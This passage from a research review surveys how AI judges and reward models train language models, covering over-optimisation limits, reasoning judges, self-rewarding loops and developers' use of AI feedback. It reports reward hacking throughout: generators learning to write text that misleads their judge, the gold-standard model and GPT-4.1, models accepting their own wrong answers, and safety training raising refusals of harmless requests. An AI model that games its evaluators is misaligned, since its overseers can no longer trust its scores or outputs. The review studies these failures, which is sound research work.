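Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Two limits apply. The first comes from the KL divergence $K$ that the generator may spend. For any positive number $t$, the gain in average reward is at most

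$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

and the tightest version, at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data impose the other limit. A set of $M$ comparisons mentions at most $2M$ answers, of which some share $p$ are suitable for a given prompt. Even with perfect knowledge of their rewards, the generator can only pick the best of these, and the best of many normal draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows very slowly with their number. Combining the limits gives

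$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

If $p$ is 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most $3.9\sigma$ and a million allow $5.4\sigma$, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by 38%. With a thousand comparisons, increasing the KL divergence beyond about 7.6 cannot raise the limit further.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule on answers from a fixed Qwen3 4B generator. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained three smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The predicted dependence on data accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. They optimised by best-of-N and by reweighting the generator's probabilities, but did not test reinforcement learning.

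The theory also assumes that comparisons provide no information about answers outside the dataset. A reward model built on a language model can often recognise a good answer it has never seen, so the limit isn't strict for real evaluators. The formula also levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, so it describes how much the data could support but not how much a generator loses by going further.

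### Judges that reason

If a larger evaluator of the same kind only raises the peak, a different kind might avoid the fall. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-standard design with judges that write out their reasoning.

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as their gold standard. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained judges to reproduce its scores, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges trained on the scores alone. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for matching its score. Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

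With non-reasoning judges, most generators eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores dropped. Larger judges delayed the drop and raised the peak gold score, but neither a KL penalty nor even the 14-billion-parameter judge prevented the drop. With reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

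For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the gold standard on a fixed test set and the gold score of the generators trained with it. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, and here it also penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

| Judge | Training | Agreement | Final gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | Scores only | 87.8 | Low |
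| 14B, non-reasoning, given criteria for each prompt | Scores only | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard was a poor predictor of training results. The 14B non-reasoning judge had higher agreement than the 4B reasoning judge that had imitated the gold standard (87.8 against 85.9), but only the smaller judge led to high gold scores. The 8B judge that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone had almost the same agreement as that 4B judge but led to reward hacking. Longer reasoning also led to better results among 8B judges that had imitated gpt-oss-120b. One that wrote 43 tokens on average led to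 worse hacking than one that wrote 200, and one that wrote about 980 gave the best results.

However, Liu and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that the high scores came from text that misled both gpt-oss-120b and the training judge. One generator that produced such text, based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 is the judge.

So a "high" in the table isn't evidence of good writing. Both kinds of judge failed, but the gold standard could detect only the non-reasoning judges' failures.

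Imitation may matter partly because a judge that learns gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also learns its weaknesses, so text that exploits the judge exploits the gold standard too. Judges trained by reinforcement learning alone would have more weaknesses of their own, which the gold standard would expose. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, and it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 was also misled and none of the judges had learned from it. The effect on the benchmark also varied with the generator. Generators based on Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B scored much lower.

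### The gap in capability between judge and generator

In mathematics, researchers can use an answer key to check whether training has improved the generator or only raised the judge's scores. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on 3,000 mathematics problems using reasoning judges that were given no reference answers. These experiments are also part of *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a longer Meta report by Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026).

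Some of the judges were ordinary Qwen3 models with a judging prompt. Others were first trained further on answers from the generator, which wrote 16 for each problem. gpt-oss-120b marked each answer right or wrong, and reinforcement learning rewarded the judge for giving the same mark. The training data had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows each judge's accuracy on held-out answers and the trained generator's results on five mathematics competitions and a physics test.

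| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Generator, mathematics | Generator, physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting generator) | – | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 56.6% | 38.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, further trained | 56.9% | 37.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.3% | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3 32B, further trained | 81.1% | 43.4% | 18.8% |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the judge has to be substantially more capable than the generator, but the table supports a weaker claim. Further training barely changed the small judge's accuracy, so there was no reason to expect it to help the generator. Without further training, the small judge still raised the mathematics score by 3.6 points, although it was no more capable than the generator.

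Only the judge's size varied in these runs, so the effect of a large gap between judge and generator also can't be separated from the effect of a strong judge. Pairing the 32B judge with generators of several sizes would help separate them. Gao and colleagues ran a similar comparison, using one reward model with two sizes of generator, and the larger generator gained less.

Further training of the 32B judge added 1.5 points to the mathematics average, but most of the gain came from one competition, where the score rose from 26.7% to 33.3%. The average on the other four rose by only 0.3 points, and the score on one of them fell by 3.5. The physics result is more encouraging, since the training problems were all mathematical. When the judges could see reference answers, further training of the 32B judge raised the mathematics average by a similar amount, from 41.2% to 43.2%. The benefit is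 probably real, but small given that the judge's accuracy improved by 11 points.

A larger judge didn't always produce a better generator. With gpt-oss-120b as a prompted judge, the generator scored 41.3% in mathematics, slightly less than with the 32B judge trained on gpt-oss-120b's labels. Three scalar reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did much worse, producing generators that scored between 29.8% and 36.1%. The one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time improved the starting generator's score by less than a percentage point.

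### Training the judge on the generator's own answers

The further training used answers from the 1.7B generator that the judge would later help train. To test whether this mattered, Whitehouse and colleagues trained two more 32B judges the same way, one on answers from a weaker Llama model and one on answers from the stronger Qwen3 8B. Each judge became more accurate on new answers from the model whose answers it had trained on. Neither improvement carried over to the 1.7B generator, which learned more from the judge trained on its own answers.

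Singh and colleagues found that judges lose accuracy as they age, and this may therefore affect training too, though the unfamiliar answers in the mathematics experiments came from different models, not from a later version of the same one. Reward variance is another possible mechanism, since it was also higher in Razin and colleagues' reward models trained on the generator's own answers.

The same mismatch may explain some of the reward hacking under non-reasoning judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments, since they trained all their judges on answers by other models. It is unlikely to explain all of the hacking, because Gao and colleagues trained their reward models on the generator's own starting answers, and optimising against them still led to reward hacking as the generator moved away from those answers.

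For DPO, which model wrote the answers seems to matter less. Sharma and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 7B on GPT-4's preferences. Mistral reached a win rate of 71.1% with its own answers and 68.5% with Llama's, while Llama reached 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. The judge stayed the same and only the answers it compared changed, so these results don't contradict the finding that a judge needs to recognise the mistakes its own generator makes.

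### Gold standards and human preference

A gold-standard model lets researchers hold the target fixed, vary one thing about the evaluator and measure the effect hundreds of times during a training run. Using a panel of human raters for this would be too expensive. What researchers can infer about human preference depends on whether the measured scores rise or fall.

A falling gold score is fairly good evidence of reward hacking, because training pushes the generator towards answers that its judge overrates, but not particularly towards good answers that the gold standard underrates. A rising gold score is more ambiguous, because the generator may have learned to produce answers that both evaluators overrate. The more closely the judge copies the gold standard, the more errors the two are likely to share.

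Gao and colleagues' gold-standard reward model was an imperfect copy of human preference, matching roughly 70% of raters' choices. If a generator were optimised directly against it, its scores would never show over-optimisation, even if people thought the answers were getting worse. The smaller reward models had the same architecture and were trained on its labels, so they probably shared some of its errors. If so, human ratings would have started to fall before the gold standard's scores did.

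Researchers can check a gold standard against people before they rely on it. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which OpenAI's o3 and a rule-based program disagreed about whether a mathematical answer was equivalent to the reference. According to human labels, o3 was right in 94% of them, which is a good reason to prefer it to the program. The check misses any mistakes that o3 and the program share. It is also easier in mathematics, where people can establish whether two expressions are equal, than in creative writing.

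Of these experiments, only Lee and colleagues' had people compare the finished generators, which were small models from 2023. People were also an imperfect standard, since adjusting for length cut the win rate for summaries from 71% to 59%. Still, a human check can be useful without covering a whole training run. Liu and colleagues found the problem with their highest-scoring generator by reading 100 of its outputs, where it appeared consistently.

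## Training experiments in which the model judges itself

A judge no more capable than its generator can still help it improve, as happened with the pair of 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen models on mathematics problems. In self-rewarding training, one model both generates and judges. The results depend heavily on whether the training used anything from outside the model, and on who measured the improvement.

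### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) set out the standard version in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written conversations and about 1,600 examples of judging built from human rankings of answers. In each round of training that followed, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt. It graded each answer three times, giving a score out of five under instructions that awarded points for qualities such as relevance and usefulness. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair, and the model was then trained on these pairs with DPO.

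| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on human data | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the judge. Both the win rates and the length of the answers doubled, and the benchmark did not yet adjust for length. The three models came in the same order in a small human evaluation, which is reassuring, although people also tend to prefer longer answers.

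The judging column measures agreement with human rankings, and its gains are much smaller. Agreement was 65.1% before the model saw any examples of judging. The human examples added nearly 14 points, and two rounds of self-rewarding added 3 more. Those rounds trained the model only to write, so the 3-point gain in judging was a side effect.

### Training the judging as well

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had the model judge its own judgements as well as write and judge answers. It wrote several judgements of the same answer, compared them in pairs and chose the better one in each pair. The researchers then used DPO to train it on pairs of the best and worst judgements, as well as on pairs of answers. Llama 3 8B Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, this time adjusted for length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The benchmark's judge was again a GPT-4 model.

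The third job has no outside reference either. A model that overrates formal letters may also prefer the judgement that praises formality.

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng et al., 2025) reran both methods on Qwen3 8B, a newer model, without the initial fine-tuning on human examples. The model's length-adjusted win rate was 52.4% before training, 51.3% after self-rewarding and 54.7% after meta-rewarding. The human examples may therefore account for much of the improvement in the original experiments. A newer model may also have less to learn from this kind of training, and researchers testing their own method have little reason to get the best results from competing methods.

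Their own method, SERL, replaces grades with comparisons. The model writes four answers to a prompt and compares every pair four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward is roughly the share of its 12 comparisons that it wins. A comparison counts only if the two answers are within about 20% of each other in length, and a win counts for more when the winner is shorter.

Each judgement also gets a reward of +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking of the two answers and −1 if it disagrees. Suppose the model drafts four job application letters. The stiffest wins 9 of its 12 comparisons and a warmer one wins 5. Every judgement in favour of the warmer letter over the stiffest then gets −1, even if the recruiter would have agreed with it. This reward makes the judge more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

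Even so, SERL raised the win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the reward for judging, the win rate rose only to 54.5%, so most of the gain depended on training both skills. GPT-4o also preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's in 62.8% of comparisons and its stories in 61.5%, counting ties as half.

SERL's rewards used no correct answers, human labels or verdicts from other models. But all of these gains were measured using model judges. Ou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts on summaries against GPT-4 Turbo's and found similar results, which is a weak check because both models come from OpenAI. Despite the length controls, the trained model's summaries were also 12% longer than the starting model's, and its stories were 21% longer.

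### Puzzles and integrals

Problems with checkable answers allow a better test, because researchers can keep the answers out of training and use them only to measure the result. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025; later renamed *RLSR*) did this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 7 can make 19 as 7 × 3 − 2. Qwen2.5 7B generated the solutions, a frozen copy of it marked them correct or incorrect, and GRPO used the marks as rewards. The judge received only the final expression, so the generator's commentary couldn't affect its verdict.

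Simonds and colleagues tried four judging prompts, and the result depended on which one they used. With three of them, training started well, but the generator then found wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and the model's self-reward diverged from its true score. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the model improved by about 20%, the same as when a program checked the arithmetic.

The rewards in that run were not based on true answers. But the researchers had repeatedly revised the prompt so that the judge would accept fewer wrong solutions, which required a way to recognise wrong solutions. The answer key therefore influenced the training through the choice of prompt. Someone tuning a prompt for judging essays would have no answer key.

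They then had the model generate 9,000 calculus practice problems and again judge its own solutions. It scored 43% on the 20 problems of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee qualifying exam, above GPT-4o's 42%. They describe this as an 8% improvement. Each problem is worth 5 percentage points, so the lead over GPT-4o is less than one problem. The improvement is about one and a half problems if 8% means percentage points, and less than one if it is relative.

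The effect of judging errors on training is clearer on an easier set of integrals, where the judge accepted about 10% of wrong solutions and rejected about 10% of right ones, yet the model kept improving. The rate of wrong acceptances rose gradually during training. Errors at that level evidently leave enough signal to learn from, at least until the generator learns to exploit them.

### Self-judging with an answer key

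Other methods improve a model's judging by giving it true answers during training. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LaSeR*, train a model to solve mathematics problems and, at the same time, to predict whether each of its solutions is right. The prediction costs almost nothing to produce. It is the probability that the model gives to one otherwise unused token immediately after the solution ends, converted to a score:

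$$r_s = \beta_v\big(\log \pi(z \mid x, y) - c\big)$$

Here $z$ is the unused token and $c$ is its typical log-probability before training, about −23 for Qwen2.5 7B. With $\beta_v = 0.1$, a log-probability of −23 gives a score of 0 and one of −13 gives a score of 1. Even at −13, the token's probability is only about 2 in a million, so learning to predict the result hardly affects the model's writing. Training penalises the squared difference between the score and the true result, taken from an answer key. Later in training, the score also makes up a tenth of the signal that GRPO uses to update the generator.

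The table compares the method with ordinary GRPO on the same problems. The judging score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy in judging its own correct solutions and its accuracy on its own incorrect ones.

| Starting model | Solving, GRPO | Solving, LaSeR | Judging, GRPO | Judging, LaSeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker 3B | 30.8% | 32.8% | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 42.7% | 49.2 | 79.6 |
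| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 45.0% | 45.5% | 38.8 | 77.6 |

Judging improved by 21 to 39 points, but solving improved by at most 2. So a model can become far better at recognising its own mistakes without becoming much better at avoiding them. Better self-judging may still be useful as a reward, because the answer key already supplied nine-tenths of the signal here and the model's own score could add little. The improved judging is more useful after training. When Yang and colleagues had models answer each problem several times and take a vote, weighting the votes by the models' own scores made the result more accurate.

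Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use a judge's comments instead of its score. A model that can't find the flaw in its own solution often can when it compares that solution with a correct one. They therefore had Qwen3 8B comment on solutions while seeing a reference solution, and trained a second copy to produce the same comments without the reference. They then froze this verifier and trained the generator, which wrote a solution, received comments and revised. An answer key determined the reward for its final attempt.

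They started from a generator that ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped improving. Its first-attempt accuracy, measured without a verifier, rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on problems that the original Qwen3 8B had failed in all 32 attempts, and from 36.7% to 47.7% on problems that the original had solved less than a fifth of the time. The same number of extra steps of ordinary reinforcement learning brought no improvement.

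Most of this gain didn't require the trained verifier. In another run, the generator commented on its own solutions, and no stage used reference solutions. Average first-attempt accuracy over the two sets rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained verifier. The answer key still decided the reward in both runs, so a bad comment could waste a revision but couldn't cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.

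Comments and scores from the same untrained model can have very different effects. When Wu and Raghunathan used the untrained verifier to guide revisions without an answer key, its scores rose with each revision but accuracy did not change.

### Self-judging and agreement among answers

Training can also reward a model for agreeing with itself when there is no answer key. The model answers a question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. This is a form of sharpening because it makes the model's most likely answer even more likely. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) compares rewards with and without answer keys. Two such methods gave one model average scores of 27.4% and 27.1% over eight benchmarks, while training with true answers gave it 34.1%. The relative difference was largest on three years of AIME problems, where the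 model scored between 5% and 9% without true answers and between 15% and 19% with them. On a set of hard science questions, the methods without true answers scored slightly higher.

Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, directly compared agreement and self-judging as sources of reward. They trained Qwen3.5 9B to interpret people's behaviour, mostly from video, with no true labels in the rewards. A frozen copy of the starting model served as the judge. The figures are averages over three runs.

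| Source of the reward | Intentions | Sentiment | Humour | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3 | 64.9 | 63.1 | 44.7 |
| Agreement among answers | 56.8 | 66.8 | 59.9 | 41.4 |
| Self-judging | 57.3 | 67.4 | 60.4 | 46.7 |
| Evidence tests | 58.5 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 75.4 |

Training on the model's own judgments beat training on agreement among its answers on all four tasks, but by only about half a point on three of them. Both methods made the model worse at recognising humour. If the same beliefs produce a model's answers and its verdicts, asking for a verdict doesn't add much to counting the answers.

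The last row shows that the same model can supply a much better signal. When the generator gave conflicting answers, the frozen copy wrote specific checks that would favour one over the other. For example, if "Nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, it might check whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words. The frozen copy then looked for this evidence in the recording or conversation, and the best-supported answer earned the reward. The checks used information that was already in the model's input but that it had evidently not used well in its direct verdicts.

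Ong and colleagues also report that the checks reversed 50% of the judge's errors about sentiment and 43% of its errors about humour. Tossing a coin would reverse half, so the training results are better evidence, particularly for sentiment and humour, where people supplied the test labels. A model graded the other two tasks. The checks also needed updating as the generator changed. In a single pair of runs on the preference task, rewriting the checks for each new set of answers led to a score of 77.8, compared with 46.6 when they stayed fixed throughout training.

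In a separate experiment, where the model trained directly on the unlabelled test questions, collecting more answers before the vote didn't reliably help. Going from 4 to 16 answers per question turned a small loss on sentiment into a gain of 4 points, but increased the loss on preferences from 8 points to 26. A larger vote identifies the model's usual answer more reliably, which hurts when that answer is wrong.

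### A pass rate that rises without accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a model's judgments of its own answers can diverge from their correctness. In each of two rounds, Qwen3 4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, judged them, and was trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou checked the results on 1,319 other problems against an answer key that was not used in training.

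The required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning and held its accuracy to about 21%. After training, the model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy was 20%.

The difference between the two figures, the judge-truth gap, follows from the judge's error rates. Let $a$ be the generator's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (the false-positive rate) and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects (the false-negative rate). The judge accepts $a(1-m)$ of all answers because they are right and it recognises them, and $(1-a)f$ because they are wrong and it misses the error. Subtracting the accuracy gives

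$$\text{gap} = a(1-m) + (1-a)f - a = (1-a)f - am$$

Before training, $a$ was 0.209 and $f$ was 0.651. The judge accepted 0.964 of the right answers, so $m$ was 0.036. These values give a pass rate of $0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651$, or 0.716, which matches the measured value. The gap is $0.515 - 0.008$, or about 0.51.

So more than two-thirds of the final gap of 0.74 existed before training, because the judge already accepted most wrong answers, and training added about 0.23. Since $f$ can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed $1-a$, which was 0.79 here. Training raised the gap most of the way to that limit.

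Zhou repeated the training with true answers in place of the judge's verdicts to check that the judge's rewards were responsible. The gap barely changed, and accuracy rose by 3 points. This control supports the claim about inflated verdicts, but it also shows that the model couldn't learn much mathematics from this short training procedure under any reward, so the flat accuracy under self-judging is weak evidence that a longer run would bring no real improvement.

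### Other judges accept the same errors

Zhou had several judges from other model families evaluate the answers from before and after training. These judges should still reject the wrong answers if the model had only learned its own judge's quirks, or if self-preference explained the inflation. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
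|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge became easier to fool, including the four not used in training. Llama changed the least and the Qwen models changed a lot, so some of what the generator learned was probably specific to its own model family.

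Requiring three judges to agree didn't solve the problem. After training, all three accepted 55% of the wrong answers, compared with about 47% ($0.91 \times 0.92 \times 0.57$) if their errors had been independent. The average over three runs was 65%. Using the three-judge panel as the reward during training was worse still. It raised the share of wrong answers that the whole panel accepted from 41% to 73%, and the share that a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel accepted from 56% to 85%.

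Zhou offers a proof of why panels fail. It assumes that each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, and that nothing else links the judges' verdicts. Wrong answers that look plausible enough to convince every judge will then pass under any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never hurts an answer. The result depends mostly on the assumption that every judge responds to plausibility. It wouldn't apply to a panel that included a calculator, because a calculator doesn't respond to plausibility.

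### Answering before judging

Making the judge answer the question itself did work. When the prompt told Qwen3 4B to recompute the solution and reject the candidate answer if unsure, the model still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, and the candidate passed only if the two matched, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could see the candidate in both cases. Hiding the candidate until the judge had answered gave almost the same result, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

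The reason is simple if the judge's answer really is independent of the one it is judging. Such a judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. If it solves a share $s$ of the problems on which the candidate is wrong, then

$$f \le 1 - s$$

Qwen3 4B solved about 93% of the problems when it could reason, so a judge that worked out its answers independently of the candidate answer would accept at most about 7% of wrong answers. The actual rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, which shows that seeing the candidate answer influenced the verdicts.

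The limit offers little protection against errors that the judge and the generator share. Large, which treats 1900 as a leap year, gets the affected dates right only a quarter of the time. Under the formula, it could therefore accept up to 75% of wrong answers, and it may come close to that figure because it always makes the same mistake. Committing to an answer first would also lead it to reject most of the correct dates.

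The fall from 71.9% to 1.2% probably reflects reasoning before the verdict as well as independence. The ordinary judge had only 256 tokens and was required to give its score before its explanation. The independent judge committed to the right answer 97% of the time, so it had evidently worked the problem out first. Reasoning alone can make a judge much more accurate.

An experiment with computer programs separates the two somewhat better, because its judges had room for long reasoning either way. Qwen3 1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, a judge chose one, and hidden tests checked the choice. When Qwen3 8B was the judge, writing its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23, which is useful but a much smaller reduction than in school mathematics. When Qwen3 1.7B judged its own programs, writing a solution first slightly increased the gap, from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of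 its solutions were wrong.

Zhou also used the remedy as the reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer, which earned the reward if it matched the judge's. After training, the judge had accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The remedy stopped the reward from being inflated, but the generator's accuracy hardly changed, much as in the run with true answers.

### Where the gap is small

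When the generator was allowed to reason, it solved between 76% and 88% of the problems, and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. The model started at 89% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the judge slightly underrated the answers there.

A capable generator has a small gap mainly because it makes few mistakes for the judge to miss. In one of the runs with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. Moving the same model to harder problems would lower its accuracy, and the gap could then grow again.

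This helps reconcile the result with the successful Countdown run. A Countdown solution contains everything needed to check it, and the most explicit prompt made the judge do so, which kept its false-positive rate low even though many solutions were wrong. In Zhou's main experiment, the generator was usually wrong and the judge usually missed the errors, which is the worst combination under the formula.

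Inflation doesn't always occur, even when a model judges itself. When Gemma 3 12B served as both generator and judge, its pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. Llama 3.1 8B, which judged its own answers more strictly, showed a weaker effect than Qwen.

The study has one author, its generators have no more than 14 billion parameters, and in practice nobody would suppress a model's reasoning when training it to do mathematics. The programming results suggest that the problem also occurs outside that artificial setting. Qwen3 1.7B, reasoning normally, wrote correct programs about 30% of the time, and it overrated its own work by 28 points before any selection or training.

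### Essays, advice and other open-ended work

The formula for the gap works for any standard that sorts answers into acceptable and unacceptable. Suppose a model writes application letters for imaginary applicants. A recruiter would invite 30% of the applicants to interview based on their letters, while the model approves 80% of the letters. The gap is 50 percentage points, and training could push it as high as 70. Because there is no hidden answer key for letters, the recruiter would have to read a sample after every round of training to measure the gap.

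The remedy is harder to apply to letters, because two good letters needn't resemble each other. A judge can write its own letter before reading the candidate's, but rewarding the candidate's letter for resembling the judge's would build the familiarity bias into the reward.

Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to a set of criteria. A persuasive letter then couldn't change the standard the model judged it by, but it could still convince the model that it met that standard. The criteria would also contain any misconceptions the model has about recruiters. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a 14-billion-parameter judge had a list of criteria for every prompt, and reward hacking still occurred.

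Evidence tests did well on tasks where the recording or conversation contained evidence for the right interpretation, so they could also help with judging some advice. If a user mentions a nut allergy and a tight budget, a model can check which of two meal plans fits both. But the conversation contains no such evidence about which plan the user would enjoy more, so the model has to rely on its general idea of what people like.

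The published gains from self-rewarding on open-ended writing may therefore mean that the model is writing better, or that it is writing more of what language models overrate. A GPT-4 benchmark can't be relied on to tell the difference, since judges from other model families were fooled by the errors in Zhou's experiments. People could tell the difference, but they would need to compare answers from successive rounds without knowing which round each came from. The answers would also need to be of similar length, since Llama 2's more than doubled in length in two rounds.

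## What developers report about AI feedback in their own training

The companies that train the largest models could run such comparisons between rounds, but they rarely publish them. Their papers and system cards describe how they trained a model and give its benchmark scores. A new model usually differs from the last one in its data, its base model and several of its rewards, so a higher score doesn't show what the judge contributed. The companies also have a commercial interest in reporting high scores. These documents are better evidence of which model judges which, and of what the judge relies on besides its own judgment.

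### Judging by written rules

Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, published in 2023, was a list of separate principles, some adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The January 2026 version is much longer and explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. In the accompanying post, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to write training conversations, produce answers that fit it and rank possible answers. Anthropic can use all of this to train future versions of Claude.

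The judge can be an earlier version of the generator, and it ranks answers against a text that people wrote. Although the text stays the same, the judge's interpretation of it can change. If one version of Claude interprets "helpful" as thorough, it will rank long answers higher, and the next version may learn that interpretation and apply it when it becomes the judge.

Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators varied the principles in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles, and the researchers trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on Anthropic's own, which shared roughly half of its ideas. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.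 Most of the results may have been similar because the judge's existing standards for a good answer matter more than the wording of the principles, or because the tests were too coarse. A third model, trained with the same judge and no principles, would have helped to separate these explanations.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches the generator the same rules that the judge is given. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) describe two stages. In the first, a reasoning model answers prompts that include the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and a judge model, also given the policy, scores each answer several times. The best examples become training data with the policy removed from the prompts, so the generator has to learn to recall the rules while it reasons. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the judge scores the generator's new answers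 against the policy, and the score becomes part of the reward.

When filtering examples, the researchers keep the lowest of the judge's scores instead of the average, because the judge sometimes misses some of an answer's mistakes. If it misses a particular violation half the time, four independent scores would all miss it only about 6% of the time. One mistaken objection can eliminate a good answer, but that matters little when the generator can easily produce more. Repeated scoring doesn't help if the judge misinterprets the policy, since it will make the same mistake every time.

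People wrote the policy, but models supplied the example answers and the verdicts. Guan and colleagues also tested the method with parts of the training removed, which few studies in this literature do. When they left the safety data out of either stage, the model was worse at refusing disallowed requests and following the policy's style rules than with the full method, but better than with no safety training. Safety training also made the model refuse harmless requests somewhat more often.

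This comparison removes a whole stage, though, rather than just the policy in the judge's prompt, so it doesn't test whether a judge relying on its own idea of safety would have trained the generator equally well. The difference could be small, because Alloula and colleagues found that judges tend to apply the standard of safety they learned in training even when the prompt sets out another.

OpenAI also used deliberative alignment for o3 and o4-mini, according to their system card. For GPT-5, it changed the judge's reward to a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, as described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). A detailed but dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 earns nothing, while an answer with a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.6 earns 0.6. A refusal earns little unless it points the user to a safe alternative.

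The developers report that, in both controlled experiments and finished products, the new method was more helpful than training on refusals, and safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends. The controlled experiments are better evidence than a comparison between two product releases, but the new method changed both the policy and the reward, so the gain can't be attributed to the judge alone.

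### The generator as its own judge

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, used self-rewarding training at a much larger scale than the academic experiments. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based rewards for questions with checkable answers and, for the rest, a reward model built from an earlier checkpoint of V3. For broader subjects, DeepSeek also followed the Constitutional AI approach and used V3's own votes on answers as feedback. It credits this feedback with a significant improvement in subjective evaluations, but reports no figures for a version of V3 trained without it.

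DeepSeek tested V3 as a judge. It scored 87.0 on RewardBench, close to the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time, and 89.6 with six votes on each pair. But the benchmark's pairs came from other models, so the scores don't show how well V3 ranked its own answers.

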